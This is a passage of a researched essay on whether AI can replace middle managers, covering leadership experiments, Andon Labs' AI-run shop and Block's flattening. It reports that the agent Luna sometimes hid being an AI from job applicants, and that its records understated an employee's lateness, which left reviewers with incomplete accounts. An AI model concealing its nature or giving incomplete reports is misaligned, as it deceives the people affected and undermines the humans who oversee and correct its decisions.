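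The results seem to carry over to real workplaces. Participants who did well in the laboratory were much more likely to be promoted in their own careers, according to LinkedIn profiles. In the 2025 version of the paper, Weidmann and colleagues also measured the skills of store managers at a large retailer. Stores whose manager scored one standard deviation higher sold 25% more, a difference of $4.1 million a year. This figure is less certain than the laboratory results, because a retailer may send its best managers to its most promising stores.

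Firms that let volunteers become managers may therefore have worse managers than they need to. A firm unhappy with its middle managers could use a test to choose them instead of replacing them with software, and the test would probably be cheaper to try.

### Leading AI agents and leading people

*Measuring and Building Human Leadership in an AI World* (Orrell and Colard, 2025) describes a follow-up in which 249 participants led both human teams and teams of AI agents through problems where each teammate held different information. Suppose a team is choosing a hotel for a conference. Everybody knows that one hotel is cheap, but only one person knows that its main hall will be closed that week. The leader can avoid booking the wrong hotel by asking each person what they know instead of simply taking a vote.

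Weidmann, Xu and Deming (2025), in *Measuring Human Leadership Skills with Artificially Intelligent Agents*, compared how well people led AI teams with their effect on human teams, which they again measured by assigning leaders to groups at random. Deming (2025), in a summary of the study, puts the correlation at 0.81, where 1 would be a perfect correlation. Successful leaders of either kind of team asked more questions, had more back-and-forth with their teammates and did better on tests of social intelligence.

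Even if AI teammates are as unrealistically cooperative as simulated customers, a test that uses them could still rank human leaders in roughly the right order, which is enough for choosing managers.

The experiments suggest that finding out who knows what, and using that knowledge, is a fairly general management skill that a short test can detect. They do not establish that people can learn this skill, because the researchers measured leaders without training them. Fluid intelligence is hard to teach. Asking more questions sounds easier to teach, and a manager could practise on AI agents and see a score the same day, but the habit may be more a sign of good leadership than a cause of it. Minni's records also do not show whether high-flyers learned to spot talent or always could.

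An AI agent could practise in the same way. Each problem ends with the hidden information revealed and a score, so models may improve quickly at this kind of leading. Career advice would remain harder to practise because a manager who recommends a move doesn't get such clear feedback. The employee may not yet know what she would be good at, so she can't tell a leader who asks. A manager finds out partly by giving her something new to do and watching how she takes to it.

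## Andon Market, a shop whose staff report to an AI agent

Manager agents in earlier experiments led simulated staff, or real people for a few shifts. Since April 2026, an agent called Luna has run Andon Market, a small San Francisco shop whose human staff open it every morning. Andon Labs, the start-up behind it, tests how AI agents behave when they run real businesses. Pirate Wires (2026) reported that the company had already put Claude, Anthropic's AI model, in charge of a vending machine at the Wall Street Journal, and that it has a café in Stockholm run by another agent, Mona.

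Andon Labs signed a three-year lease, gave $100,000 to Luna, an AI agent that runs on Claude, and told it to open a shop and make a profit. *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026) lists Luna's tools as a company card, internet access, email, a phone line and the shop's security cameras. Luna used these to design the brand, choose the stock, set prices and opening hours, commission a mural and hire staff. The staff greet customers and restock the shelves, according to *We visited San Francisco's AI-run store so you don't have to* (Axios, 2026).

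Luna is closer to a middle manager than a chief executive, although Bloomberg's *An AI Agent Takes Over a Store and Orders Too Many Candles* (2026) described it as effectively the latter. It manages employees, but it takes problems it can't solve to what it calls "the Board" at Andon Labs, as it explained in Andon Market's *On Running a Real Business*. Andon Labs' staff also approve large purchases, Moneywise reported.

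Andon Labs is the employees' legal employer and guarantees their pay. In its launch post, the company wrote that no one's livelihood depended on an AI's judgement alone, but added "For now" (Fortune, 2026).

### Hiring, stock and shifts

Luna advertised on the job site Indeed, interviewed applicants by phone and turned at least one down for lack of retail experience. It began with two employees and had hired three people by the summer. Luna told applicants that it was an AI if they asked, but it "didn't always lead with it", as Good Morning America quoted Andon Labs. According to daily.dev's *We gave an AI a 3 year retail lease in SF*, a summary of the launch post, Luna did not disclose this when it judged that doing so would hurt its chances of hiring.

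The agent may have gained little by not telling applicants it was an AI, since few people in the Philippine recruitment experiment refused to talk to an interviewer that introduced itself as one. Its silence was also a bad start with staff who would have to rely on what it told them.

Luna may also have been paying female employees less than male ones. *That AI Store Manager In Cow Hollow Just Fired Its First Human* (Barmann, 2026) links to an April report of this on the same local news site, SFist. One gap among so few people doesn't establish a bias, but an employer may have to answer for such a gap in court, and the employer here is Andon Labs.

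The stock was odd. A New York Times reporter, quoted by the Retail Owners Institute, found two boxes of an imitation Connect Four, four copies of a book about mushrooms and a great many candles. The Stockholm café's purchases were worse. *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm* (Willison, 2026) describes how Mona ordered 120 eggs for a kitchen with no stove, and 22.5 kg of tinned tomatoes for fresh sandwiches. The baristas put Mona's strangest purchases on a shelf they called the "Hall of Shame". The lack of a stove was simple local information that Mona could have got with one message to a barista, but it didn't ask before ordering.

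Luna also made mistakes with the rota. It left an employee off the schedule for opening day and approved a seven-day working week, which can oblige a Californian employer to pay premium wages. The source is TechFeed, a Japanese site that summarised an article in The Decoder. TechFeed also reports that Luna and Mona together approved all 26 leave requests they received and gave no warnings for 27 unexcused late arrivals.

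### Seventeen late arrivals

Luna wrote a staff handbook six days before it hired the employee it would later recommend dismissing. Under its rules, three unexcused late arrivals within 30 days would bring a formal written warning, and repeated lateness could lead to dismissal, according to The Star's *A real-life Terminator* (2026), a reprint of a report by Inc.

The employee was then late for 17 of 23 shifts. Only six shifts were on time, so the third late arrival came by the ninth shift. Under Luna's own rule, the employee was due a written warning within about a month, assuming they had no good excuses and worked at least a few shifts a week. On one shift the employee was working alone and opened the shop 68 minutes late. Luna formally recorded six of the late arrivals and let the other eleven pass.

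Besides being late, the employee asked to buy snacks with the company card and bought them even after Luna withdrew its approval. Another time, the employee announced a trip to a store, and Luna wrote "STOP" because nobody else was there to watch the shop.

Reports differ on what Luna did about all this. Stan writes that it gave progressive warnings and arranged extra training for months but never took the step that would have put the job at risk. Goryachev, a commentator, writes that it let every late arrival pass without a warning. Stan's version is more likely, since Andon Labs' staff later referred to a written warning that the employee had received. 凤凰网's *全球首例AI老板炒员工真相* (2026), a Chinese report, adds that Luna once told the employee not to worry too much about being late. An employee who gets both warnings and reassurance can't tell how serious the problem is.

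By then Luna had lost track of the handbook. An agent like this can process only a limited amount of text at once, so it stores older material in notes that it has to search. Presumably an ordinary message such as "running late, sorry" didn't prompt it to look for an attendance policy.

Andon Labs' staff stepped in and told Luna to search its memory thoroughly for the guidelines and to consider whether the employee was "really the right fit". Luna found the handbook and proposed only a warning. Scottish Legal News' *And finally… misanthropic* calls this a formal warning, while TechFeed says it would have been spoken. A researcher then pointed out there had already been several formal talks, including the written warning.

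Luna went through the whole history only at this point. It listed lateness, misuse of company money, ignored instructions and unreliability. It recommended dismissal, but offered a final written warning with a two-week improvement plan as an alternative. People at Andon Labs reviewed the recommendation and carried out the dismissal. Luna had advised doing this in a conversation, so a human had to hold it.

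The headline of Perrigo's (2026) TIME exclusive, *Claude Was Put in Charge of Human Workers—and Fired One*, overstates the model's role in the firing. The two prompts that mattered both pushed toward dismissal, because a boss who asks whether somebody is really the right fit usually already has doubts. *AI-Informed Dismissal* (Corbeels, 2026) more accurately describes the event as a recommendation that humans shaped and carried out. Andon Labs itself said that it had to remind Luna to act.

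Two people who still worked in the shop reacted differently. One told Pirate Wires that it was the easiest job he had ever had and called his supervisor "a damn near non-entity". He wasn't upset about the dismissal, since he had found his colleague unreliable and strange to work with, and was more worried that Luna wasn't running the shop profitably. Another said that the arrangement made him feel sick but that he needed the work, according to a Ukrainian summary of TIME's report. He thought that having enough money to do something was no reason to do it. These are only two accounts from a tiny staff, and the dismissed worker's might differ from both.

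### Whether a better model would have managed better

Andon Labs gave the same case to seven AI models, three times each, and then repeated the test with Luna's search for a replacement. The applicant Luna favoured had missed the first interview and changed jobs often. TechFeed reports the results.

| Question | Answers |
|---|---|
| Should the employee go? | Four of the seven models recommended dismissal every time; GPT-5.6 Terra never did |
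| Should the shop hire this applicant? | Yes in all 21 runs |
| And after a reminder of how the last employee had behaved? | 18 of 21 now wanted to check references first |
| And after none of the referees could be reached? | 17 of 21 recommended hiring anyway |

More capable models recommended dismissal more consistently. Andon Labs later tested the older GPT-4o, which has a reputation for flattering its users, and it recommended dismissal in only 20% of runs. But three runs per model are too few to say much about consistency. A model that recommends dismissal 70% of the time will do so in all three runs about a third of the time (0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 ≈ 0.34).

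The replays also appear to begin after a human has asked about the employee's future. They show what a model concludes when asked, but Luna's main failing was that it didn't raise the matter unprompted. Lukas Petersson, a co-founder of Andon Labs, said a human manager would have dismissed the employee much sooner.

A firm could fix much of this without waiting for a better model. Counting late arrivals meets every criterion for a quantifiable task, and years ago Amazon's software was already counting idle minutes against a table of penalties. A few lines of ordinary code could send Luna the relevant page of the handbook after the third late arrival. Better memory and agents that periodically check their own rules would also help.

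Hiring was different because the failure was one of judgement, and it appeared in every model. The models had the applicant's history but read frequent job changes as broad experience. Luna itself gave the applicant a paid trial shift without having reached any of the referees, then again recommended hiring them. The applicant would have got the job if Andon Labs hadn't insisted on at least one reference. A reminder changed most of the models' answers, so a good checklist might help a lot, but somebody has to know what to put on it.

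Luna was still in charge in December 2026. A photograph with KQED's *When Your Boss Is AI (And Can Fire You)*, published on 2 December, shows a tablet on the shop's counter that lists Luna's model as Claude Fable 5.2. Reports in August had named two older models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.8. The shop had lost almost $40,000 by mid-August, according to the Ukrainian summary of TIME's report. The tablet also shows the figure $26,247.21 with no explanation. If that is what remains of the original $100,000, the shop lost roughly another $34,000 in the autumn.

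A shop selling candles and books in an expensive district could lose money under any manager, so the losses are weak evidence about how well Luna manages people. The losses still affect the staff, who will need other jobs if the money runs out.

### Promises too open-ended to write down

Even if Luna's memory worked perfectly, one of the best remaining arguments for human managers would come from the economics of incomplete contracts, which are agreements that leave some of the parties' obligations undecided. Ronald Coase pointed out in 1937 that an employment contract doesn't list the worker's tasks. The worker agrees, within limits, to do what the employer asks later. Herbert Simon expressed the idea mathematically in 1951 and noted that workers will accept a wider range of orders if they expect the boss to consider their interests.

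Much of what a worker gets in return is just as vague. A promise to "make it up to you after Christmas" is worth something to a shop assistant who covers her colleague's Sundays in December, but no court could enforce it, so she has to trust somebody to keep it.

Economists have shown when such a promise keeps itself. Suppose that each month the assistant's flexibility is worth $300 to the shop and costs her $150 in inconvenience. The shop returns the favour with better shifts, which cost it $200 and are worth $200 to her. The shop gains $100 a month. If it breaks its word once, it saves $200, but she stops helping. If p is the chance that she will still be there in any following month, keeping the promise pays when

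100 × p / (1 − p) ≥ 200,

that is, when p is at least two-thirds. In a steady job p is well above that, and self-interest is enough. When the shop may close or she is about to leave, it pays to cheat her, and only a manager who cares about keeping promises will protect her.

The manager's memory also matters. She keeps helping only if the manager returns the favour often enough to cover her $150, so the manager can forget it at most one time in four. Luna recorded 6 of 17 late arrivals. An agent that remembered favours at the same rate would return about $71 a month on average, so she would be worse off if she kept helping.

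Software could, however, be better at this than people. Promises are often lost when a manager leaves, but a log would preserve them. Managers at the multinational in Minni's study changed teams about every two years. David Kreps argued in 1990 that staff often trust the reputation of the firm, which outlasts any one boss, and a firm whose agents reliably kept small promises could earn a good reputation. Language models also make it easier to record more, including who covered which Sunday and what the manager offered in return.

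This reply deals with forgetting but is less convincing about bad faith. Andrei Shleifer and Lawrence Summers argued in 1988 that firms gain by appointing managers known to keep their word, because staff will then work in return for unwritten promises, and that a new owner can profit by replacing those managers and breaking the promises. Staff can at least see when a human manager has been replaced. The owner of an AI manager could change its instructions overnight, and the person who covered the Sundays would not find out until January.

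Petersson has a similar worry about the models themselves. He told Inc. that developers increasingly train them to be ruthless and pursue goals, and that people might not want to live with AI bosses like that. He also complained that Anthropic's document on how Claude should behave doesn't cover AIs as employers of people, as Sources' *What happens when AI runs a store* reports. Luna had the opposite fault and was far too soft. But an agent that approves every request also fails to keep an open-ended promise to treat people fairly, because the colleagues who came on time got nothing for it.

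A firm could partly answer the objection by publishing its agent's instructions to staff and telling them about every change. That would make cheating visible, but someone would still have to decide what a fair share of the good shifts is.

### Someone to answer for a dismissal

Luna told Sherwood News that the shop's success or failure "is on me". It is hard to see what this could mean, since nobody can sue Luna, cut its pay or ruin its career, and Andon Labs bears the losses. Goryachev draws the usual conclusion that a company can delegate authority to an agent but a person remains accountable.

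The argument for keeping people in charge of dismissals builds on this. Losing an income is serious, so an employee who is dismissed should be able to demand reasons from someone who could have decided otherwise and who will face consequences if the decision was wrong. An AI can give reasons, and Luna's list was probably better organised than most managers' would be, but an AI can't face those consequences. A manager who has to tell an employee face to face has a motive to check the facts first.

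Defenders of automation reasonably point out that the employer is liable for a wrongful dismissal whether a manager or a program made the choice. Human managers also are not always held responsible in practice. The Amazon manager who disciplined a worker over trips to the toilet could point to the thirty-minute rule, and many people in large firms say that a decision was made elsewhere. A named executive who must sign off on every dismissal might be easier to hold to account than a supervisor and a personnel department that blame each other.

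The argument also justifies keeping fewer managers than it seems to. Suppose a firm runs a hundred shops like Andon Market with three employees each, and a tenth of the staff face dismissal every year. If a human reviewer spends a whole day on each of those 30 cases, the firm needs six weeks of one person's time a year rather than a manager in every shop.

The difficulty with this arrangement is that the reviewer may see only Luna's account, which can be wrong or incomplete. Luna's formal records showed an employee late for 6 of 23 shifts, or 26%, when the true figure was 74%. This error favoured the employee, but another might not. "Misused company money" is a fair summary of the snack purchase, but it leaves out that Luna had first approved it. A reviewer who read only the summary would sign without knowing this, though the messages might have led them to a milder view.

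At Andon Labs, a few researchers were watching one shop, and they knew its history better than the agent did. But with this kind of oversight, an employer can keep asking an agent until it recommends dismissal, then present the choice as the software's. Executives may soon face this problem often. In a survey by the research firm Gartner, cited by Goryachev, 27% of 469 senior executives expected their organisations to run mainly without human intervention by the end of 2028. Such forecasts are often wrong, but they show what many firms are aiming for.

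### The law on automated dismissal

An employer in California can normally dismiss someone at any time for almost any reason, except an illegal one such as race or retaliation for a complaint. The handbook that Luna lost track of promised the employee more of a procedure than the law requires. In Sweden, where Mona works, an employer needs objective grounds to dismiss a permanent employee, so it could lose a dismissal case because of patchy records.

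In July 2025, Fortune (2025) reported that Colorado had passed a law on what AI may do to employees and that California was still debating its bills. Colorado then delayed its law, which as passed in 2024 would have let people appeal to a human where feasible. California's legislature approved a "No Robo Bosses" bill, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in October 2025 because he thought it was too broad. Several other rules apply to dismissals.

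| Rule | What it asks of the employer | Effect on a shop like Andon Market |
|---|---|---|
| EU Platform Work Directive, due in national law by 2 December 2026 | A human takes any decision to end a contract or account, gives written reasons and answers a request for review within two weeks | None, because it covers only platforms such as ride-hailing and delivery apps |
| EU data protection law | No serious decision by software alone, with some exceptions | Applies in Stockholm; a genuine human review satisfies it |
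| Illinois law, in force since January 2026 | Tell staff when AI plays a part in hiring, discipline or dismissal | Would require a notice |
| California's vetoed bill | No dismissal that relies on software alone | Andon Labs' review would probably have been enough |
| California privacy rules, from January 2027 | Notice, and a way to opt out or appeal, if software replaces the human decision | Probably too small to be covered |

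Most of these rules depend on whether a human really made the decision. In April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal considered this question for drivers whose accounts Uber had closed over suspected fraud. Uber said its staff had reviewed the cases, but the court found that for several drivers this review had been little more than symbolic, and treated the decisions as automated.

Andon Labs would pass such a test easily, since its staff raised the matter, supplied the missing facts and could have said no. The firm with a hundred shops would find it harder, because its reviewer would have to read the messages, talk to the employee and sometimes overrule the agent. A court might well ask how often that had happened.

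## Block and the removal of management layers

Andon Labs put an AI agent in charge of three shop workers. Block, the American payments company behind Cash App and Square, wants software to coordinate almost 6,000 people without a permanent layer of middle managers. In February 2026 it announced that it would cut more than 4,000 of its roughly 10,000 jobs. Five weeks later its chief executive, Jack Dorsey, published a design for the remaining company in *From Hierarchy to Intelligence* (2026), an essay he wrote with Roelof Botha of the venture capital firm Sequoia Capital. Botha is also the lead independent director on Block's board, as Payments Dive notes, so he has an interest in the plan's success.

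### Hierarchy as a way of moving information

Dorsey and Botha begin with the Roman army, in which eight soldiers shared a tent and a leader, a centurion led ten such groups, and sixty centuries made up a legion of about 5,000. They think one person can lead between three and eight others, a limit the Romans had already found. If each leader has few people, an organisation needs many layers, and information moves slowly through them. On this account, armies, railways and modern firms all have hierarchies because they had no other way to move information among thousands of people.

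Suppose a firm has 4,096 front-line workers and each manager can lead eight people. The firm needs 512 first-line managers, 64 managers above them and 8 above those, for a total of 584 between the workers and the chief executive. News from the front line passes through three managers on the way up. If each one leaves out or garbles a fifth of the important information, about half of it arrives (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 ≈ 0.51). If each manager could lead 64 people, the firm would need only 64 middle managers, and four-fifths of the information would arrive. The arithmetic resembles Garicano's model, except that managers here relay facts instead of answering questions.

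Companies have tried to do without managers before. According to Dorsey and Botha, the shoe retailer Zappos abolished management titles and lost many staff, Spotify gradually returned to conventional management as it grew, and the games company Valve struggled to extend its flat structure beyond a few hundred people. They think these attempts failed because nothing except managers could carry information, and that AI now can.

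Their replacement is a "company world model", an AI system that continuously tracks what each team is building, what is stuck and where money and people are going. Block can attempt this because its staff work remotely, so nearly all their decisions, discussions, designs and code are recorded. A second model uses payments data to track customers. If it detects that a restaurant's cash is running low before a quiet season, software can offer the owner a short loan without a product manager planning it. When the software has no suitable product to offer, Block learns what to build next.

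Three roles remain. Individual contributors build and run the systems, and the world model gives them the context that a manager used to supply. Directly responsible individuals, or DRIs, each own a problem for a limited time. A DRI might have 90 days to stop merchants in some market from leaving Square, with authority to draw on several teams. Player-coaches help other people develop while still writing code or designing products.

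This argument is better than the usual complaint that managers are slow, because it explains why earlier attempts failed and gives a condition for success, that work must leave records. Software teams come close to meeting this condition. In the Copilot study, developers with free access to the AI tool asked each other for less help. Block is also adding to its records. In July 2026 it released Buzz, a workplace chat platform that gives AI agents their own accounts and permissions and logs everything they do, according to PYMNTS's *Dorsey’s Block Turns AI Agents Into Real Employees* (2026). Hospital wards and shops are much further from meeting the condition.

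According to Tangermann's *Jack Dorsey's New Company Falling Apart*, Dorsey required staff to send him weekly updates even before the February cut, and reportedly had AI summarise them. Reading 10,000 emails at one minute each would take 167 of the week's 168 hours. A summary lets a chief executive hear something from everybody, but the software has to choose what to leave out, which was the hardest of the controller's five steps in preparing a report.

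In Dorsey and Botha's design, people supply intuition, cultural context, a sense of who trusts whom, and "the feeling in a room". They also make ethical decisions and handle situations that are new or where a mistake could ruin the company. Player-coaches look after people's growth, so someone still does the kind of work that made good managers valuable in Minni's study.

That work limits how flat a firm can become. A player-coach who meets each person for half an hour a week, and spends a quarter of a 40-hour week on these meetings, can manage at most 20 people. The firm with 4,096 workers then needs 205 player-coaches and about 11 people to manage them. That is 63% fewer middle managers than before, but they still form two layers.

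### What has happened at Block

Dorsey traces the decision to the end of 2025, when he and other leaders spent the holidays trying new AI models. As Burleigh (2026) recounts in *Twitter cofounder Jack Dorsey breaks down his thought process*, they then asked how few people Block would need to keep its services running, satisfy regulators, and meet its promises to investors while rebuilding the company. They decided to cut 40% of staff, a figure that included a margin for mistakes, and Dorsey has since admitted that they made mistakes.

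Block's staff cut reached far beyond managers. The most specific figures on management come second-hand, from a personal blog. In *Coexisting with AI*, Chiang relays a Block executive's account that the company removed 50–60% of its management layers, leaving most product lines with two or three. Development teams now have one to six people, and the executive said meetings fell by 70–80%. By the arithmetic above, a company that automated its reporting but kept its coaching would have roughly two or three layers.

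Block's results since then have been strong. In the third quarter of 2026, gross profit rose 22% from a year earlier to $3.24 billion, and adjusted operating income rose from $480 million to $923 million. The company also raised its forecast for the year (Shaju and Srivastava, 2026, *Block raises full-year profit outlook as Cash App drives Q3 growth*).

We can roughly estimate how much of that improvement came from having fewer staff. Gross profit rose by about $584 million, while losses on loans and payments, which Block subtracts further down its accounts, rose by about $238 million. The difference, $346 million, accounts for most of the $443 million rise in operating income. The remaining $97 million or so came from lower costs elsewhere. Spending on product development fell by 11%, or about $80 million, according to figures in 商傳媒's *金融科技巨頭單季毛利衝 32 億美元 多西推企業 AI 搶市* (2026), a Taiwanese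 report.

This calculation probably understates the effect of the cut, because payroll would otherwise have grown with the business. Block projects savings of $800–900 million a year, or a little over $200 million a quarter. By that estimate, the layoffs account for about half of the improvement, rather than about a fifth. Either way, growth accounts for much of the improvement, and 24/7 Wall St.'s *Block (XYZ) Q3 2026* (2026) attributes that growth mostly to Cash App's lending, which increased by 40%. Some of those loans may still go bad.

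The results show that Block could lose two-fifths of its staff and keep growing for at least two quarters, but they give little evidence about whether software now does the coordinating. Dorsey said in August that the company was developing and shipping products faster than before, as Adams (2026) reported in *Block's Dorsey evangelizes AI reorganization for financial services*. But Block has a commercial interest in promoting AI, since in the autumn it launched Builderlab, which offers its internal tools to other businesses.

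In February Dorsey had justified making one large cut by saying that repeated rounds destroy morale and trust. On 4 November Block notified more employees of layoffs in customer operations, risk operations and a team that produces training and other content. According to Baller Alert's *Block Layoffs Continue as Jack Dorsey Cuts Jobs Again*, which relays reporting by Business Insider, the internal message mentioned better tools for routine tasks and changes in reporting lines but did not name AI. Block did not disclose the number of layoffs and declined to comment.

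Accounts from staff are mostly bleak. Naoko Takeda, who kept her job in February and then resigned, wrote on LinkedIn that Block had dismissed about 70% of her own and neighbouring teams. Her only remaining teammate had started three days earlier. Human Resources Director's *Inside Block's major lay-off* reports that she had seen very limited gains from AI, too little to justify losing so much knowledge. Although people who resign in protest are not representative of staff, her case points to a weakness in the design. A world model can retain what her colleagues wrote down, but a new hire would normally have learned the rest by asking them.

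### Conflicts that information does not settle

Dorsey and Botha describe a firm whose people differ mainly in what they know, but other theories start from the fact that people in a firm also want different things. In *A Behavioral Theory of the Firm* (1963), Richard Cyert and James March described a company as a coalition of groups with conflicting goals. The economist Oliver Williamson argued in the 1970s that a boss can settle by order a dispute that two separate companies would haggle over or take to court. If these theories are right, hierarchy settles conflicts of interest, divides up scarce people and money, and makes the losing side accept the decision, as well as routing information.

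Block's lending business has this kind of conflict because the same loans that raise gross profit also raise losses. Suppose one DRI is responsible for keeping merchants and wants easier loans for restaurants, while another is responsible for loan losses and wants stricter checks. Both need the lending team, which has time for only one project this quarter. Easier loans would actually be worth $2 million to Block, and stricter checks $3 million.

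If both DRIs report honest estimates, software can pick the right project. But the first DRI is accountable only for merchant departures, so she has a reason to claim that her project is worth $4 million. If the software uses that figure, the mistake costs Block $1 million. Recording more messages would not help much, because the software lacks her honest estimate and she gains by withholding it. Department heads pad their budget requests for the same reason.

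Software can handle cases like this well. When the 90 days are over, it can compare her forecast with the result and discount her next one accordingly. Few managers track forecasts this carefully. The method works less well for a project that takes years to pay off, or one whose benefits nobody can separate from the growth of the business.

Enforcing the decision is harder. The DRI who loses may ask an engineer on the lending team for a favour, or complain to an executive. A manager with influence over pay and promotions can stop this. The next table shows who does each part of a middle manager's work in the essay's design.

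| Part of the work | Who does it |
|---|---|
| Passing information up and down | The company world model |
| Setting priorities | DRIs |
| Moving people between projects | DRIs |
| Developing people | Player-coaches |
| Choosing between two DRIs who want the same people | Nobody named |
| Pay, promotion and dismissal | Nobody named |

Someone at Block must be doing the work in the last two rows, probably either executives or whoever has informal influence. Nir Halevy, who studies organisations at Stanford, says supposedly flat firms develop informal hierarchies. In Human Resources Director's *Flatter isn't always better* (2026), he too points to Valve, which claims to have had no bosses since 1996 but pays people differently. An informal hierarchy can be worse for staff than an official one, because they may not know whom to appeal to.

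DRIs therefore do much of a middle manager's work. They set priorities, move people between teams and answer for the outcome. But a DRI assigned to a problem for 90 days has less reason than a permanent department head to hoard staff or defend a budget. She also has little reason to care what happens to the engineers she borrowed, and cannot promise them anything for next year. Player-coaches could make up for this if they stay with the same people. A player-coach who still writes code but leads staff and answers to somebody above is also a middle manager in the ordinary sense.

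An AI could recommend which DRI should get the lending team, and people might usually follow its advice. In 1997, Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole distinguished formal authority, which is the right to decide, from real authority, which is actual control over decisions and often belongs to whoever has the information. If Block's staff come to rely on the world model, much of the real authority will belong to the people who choose its data and goals, and those people work for Dorsey.

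### Predictions since 1958

The idea that computers would move power to the top of firms is nearly as old as business computing. *Management in the 1980's* (1958), by Harold Leavitt and Thomas Whisler, helped introduce the phrase "information technology" and predicted its effects on large firms. Frederick Taylor's scientific management had moved the planning of factory work from workers to managers, and Leavitt and Whisler thought computers would similarly take planning away from middle managers. Many middle jobs would become routine and lose pay and status, while a smaller group of planners and analysts would join the top ranks. Firms would become more centralised, and their organisation charts would look like a football balanced on the point of a church bell.

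Managers instead became a larger share of American employment over the following decades, and Zhang's finding that middle management has expanded is consistent with this. But the structure of large firms did change near the top.

Raghuram Rajan and Julie Wulf measured the removal of management layers in *The Flattening Firm* (2006), using a pay consultancy's records of job descriptions and reporting lines at more than 300 large American firms from 1986 to 1998. The average number of people reporting directly to the chief executive rose from about four to about eight, and the number of levels between the chief executive and division heads fell by more than a quarter. The data cover senior managers, not lower-level supervisors such as those who run warehouse shifts.

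Computers were not necessarily the cause. Wulf and Maria Guadalupe later studied the 1989 trade agreement between the United States and Canada, which exposed some American industries to more foreign competition than others. Firms that faced more new competition flattened their hierarchies more. Competitive pressure can evidently lead a company to remove layers regardless of what its software can do.

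Flatter firms did not necessarily hand decisions down, either. Guadalupe, Wulf and Hongyi Li found that the typical top team grew from about five people to ten between the mid-1980s and the mid-2000s, and that heads of functions such as finance and technology accounted for about three-quarters of the growth. Wulf concluded that chief executives were often flattening their firms to get closer to the business and control more of it. Block had already taken that route in July 2024, when Dorsey abolished its separate business units and grouped everybody by function, such as engineering or sales (Fortune, 2024).

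Whether technology decentralizes or centralizes decisions seems to depend on what it makes easier. Nicholas Bloom, Luis Garicano, Raffaella Sadun and John Van Reenen tested this in *The Distinct Effects of Information Technology and Communication Technology on Firm Organization* (2014), using data on about 1,000 manufacturers in the United States and Europe. They asked, for example, how much a plant manager could invest without head office's approval.

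Plant managers had more freedom where software gave them current figures on stock, orders and costs. Where plants used design and production software, shop-floor workers had more freedom and managers had wider spans of control. Internal computer networks, which make it easier to ask somebody else, were associated with less freedom. Well-run firms might simply buy better software, so the researchers also used factors that affect technology but are unlikely to affect management directly. Firms near the headquarters of SAP, the German company that led the market for planning software, were more likely to use such programs, and telephone and data charges differed between countries because of regulation.

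An AI with access to information from across the company makes it easier to inform both employees and the chief executive. An engineer can ask it why the lending team changed a rule and then decide for herself, which is the future Dorsey and Botha describe. But it can also give the chief executive a daily report on the work of 6,000 people, which will tempt him to make more of the decisions himself. The weekly emails to Dorsey served this second purpose. Comparing what Block employees could spend or launch without approval before and after February would test which effect is stronger.

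### Managers' jobs from 2022 to 2026

If firms were replacing middle managers on a large scale, it should show up in figures on jobs, job advertisements and team sizes. The evidence is patchy, because official statistics don't separate middle managers from other managers and private data firms use their own definitions. The table shows some of the most widely quoted American figures. Its rows come, in order, from the Bureau of Labor Statistics; Revelio Labs, which analyses online job advertisements; Gusto, a payroll company for small businesses; Gallup, which surveyed employees; and Live Data Technologies, which tracked people's job changes.

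| Measure | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Employees in management occupations | About 9.9 million (May 2022) | About 10.5 million (May 2023) |
| Advertisements for middle managers | 100 (spring 2022) | About 58 (end of 2024) |
| People per manager, small firms | Just over 3 (2019) | Nearly 6 (2025) |
| People per manager, average | 10.9 (2024) | 12.1 (2025) |
| Middle managers' share of layoffs | About 20% (2018) | Almost a third (2023) |

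Advertisements for middle managers fell by about 42% in under three years. Over the same period, the hiring boom of 2021–22 ended and Indeed's index of all American job advertisements fell by roughly 30%. Most of the decline therefore reflects a weaker job market, though managers did somewhat worse than others. The number of people in management jobs kept rising in the first year of the decline, but that figure includes chief executives and people with the title of manager who lead nobody, and the Bureau warns against close comparisons between years.

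The figures on team size are more striking and suggest that the remaining managers have more people to look after. But a few managers with very large teams can pull up the average, and Gallup found that this explained much of the rise it measured. Meta's AI team has 50 employees per manager, according to *Jack Dorsey and Roelof Botha think AI can make middle management obsolete* (Munis, 2026). Weekly half-hour one-to-one meetings with that many people would take a manager 25 hours a week.

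In a survey by the consultancy Korn Ferry, 41% of 15,000 professionals worldwide said their companies had cut management layers in 2025, according to Goldman (2026) in *AI agents are flattening corporate hierarchies*. The question does not distinguish between firms that merged two posts and firms that removed a whole rank. Korn Ferry has warned that companies that cut middle managers may lose a vital link with their employees, although it earns money by advising on such matters.

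Amazon is the largest well-documented case. In September 2024 its chief executive, Andy Jassy, told each of its main divisions to raise the ratio of individual contributors to managers by at least 15% within about six months. To do this without hiring, a group with 100 individual contributors and 20 managers would have to get by with about 17 managers, a cut of 13%. Late in 2025 Amazon announced 14,000 corporate job cuts, roughly 4% of its corporate staff, partly to remove layers. It announced about 16,000 more in January 2026. Jassy had complained of well-meaning managers who "want to put their fingerprint on everything", Munis writes, but many of the people cut in the first round were not managers.

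### AI or ordinary cost-cutting

Language models cannot have caused some of these changes. Advertisements for managers began to fall in the spring of 2022, before ChatGPT appeared that November. Jassy told investors in October 2025 that the latest cuts were about culture and not really due to AI, at least for the moment.

Other firms do attribute their job cuts to AI. Cloudflare, which provides internet security, cut about a fifth of its staff in 2026 while reporting record revenue. Goldman reports that its chief executive, Matthew Prince, said most of those who left were "measurers", meaning people in middle management, finance, legal work and auditing. The company kept engineers and salespeople and was still recruiting in areas that drive growth. A company in trouble would be less likely to do both, so his explanation is plausible. The cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase cut 14% of its staff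 in May and, like Block, replaced managers with player-coaches.

Critics doubt that AI is the main reason for Block's layoffs. The company grew from about 4,000 employees at the end of 2019 to almost 13,000 at the end of 2023, and it went through several rounds of layoffs before it cited AI as the cause. Jason Karsh, a former employee, called the February cut "organizational bloat wearing an AI costume", and an analyst at the bank Mizuho thought that most of the cuts probably had nothing to do with AI, according to Tangermann's *Jack Dorsey Isn’t Telling the Real Story About Block’s AI Layoffs*. Aaron Zamost, Block's former head of communications, pointed out that the company had shrunk its policy team and removed diversity roles, which looks like ordinary cost management.

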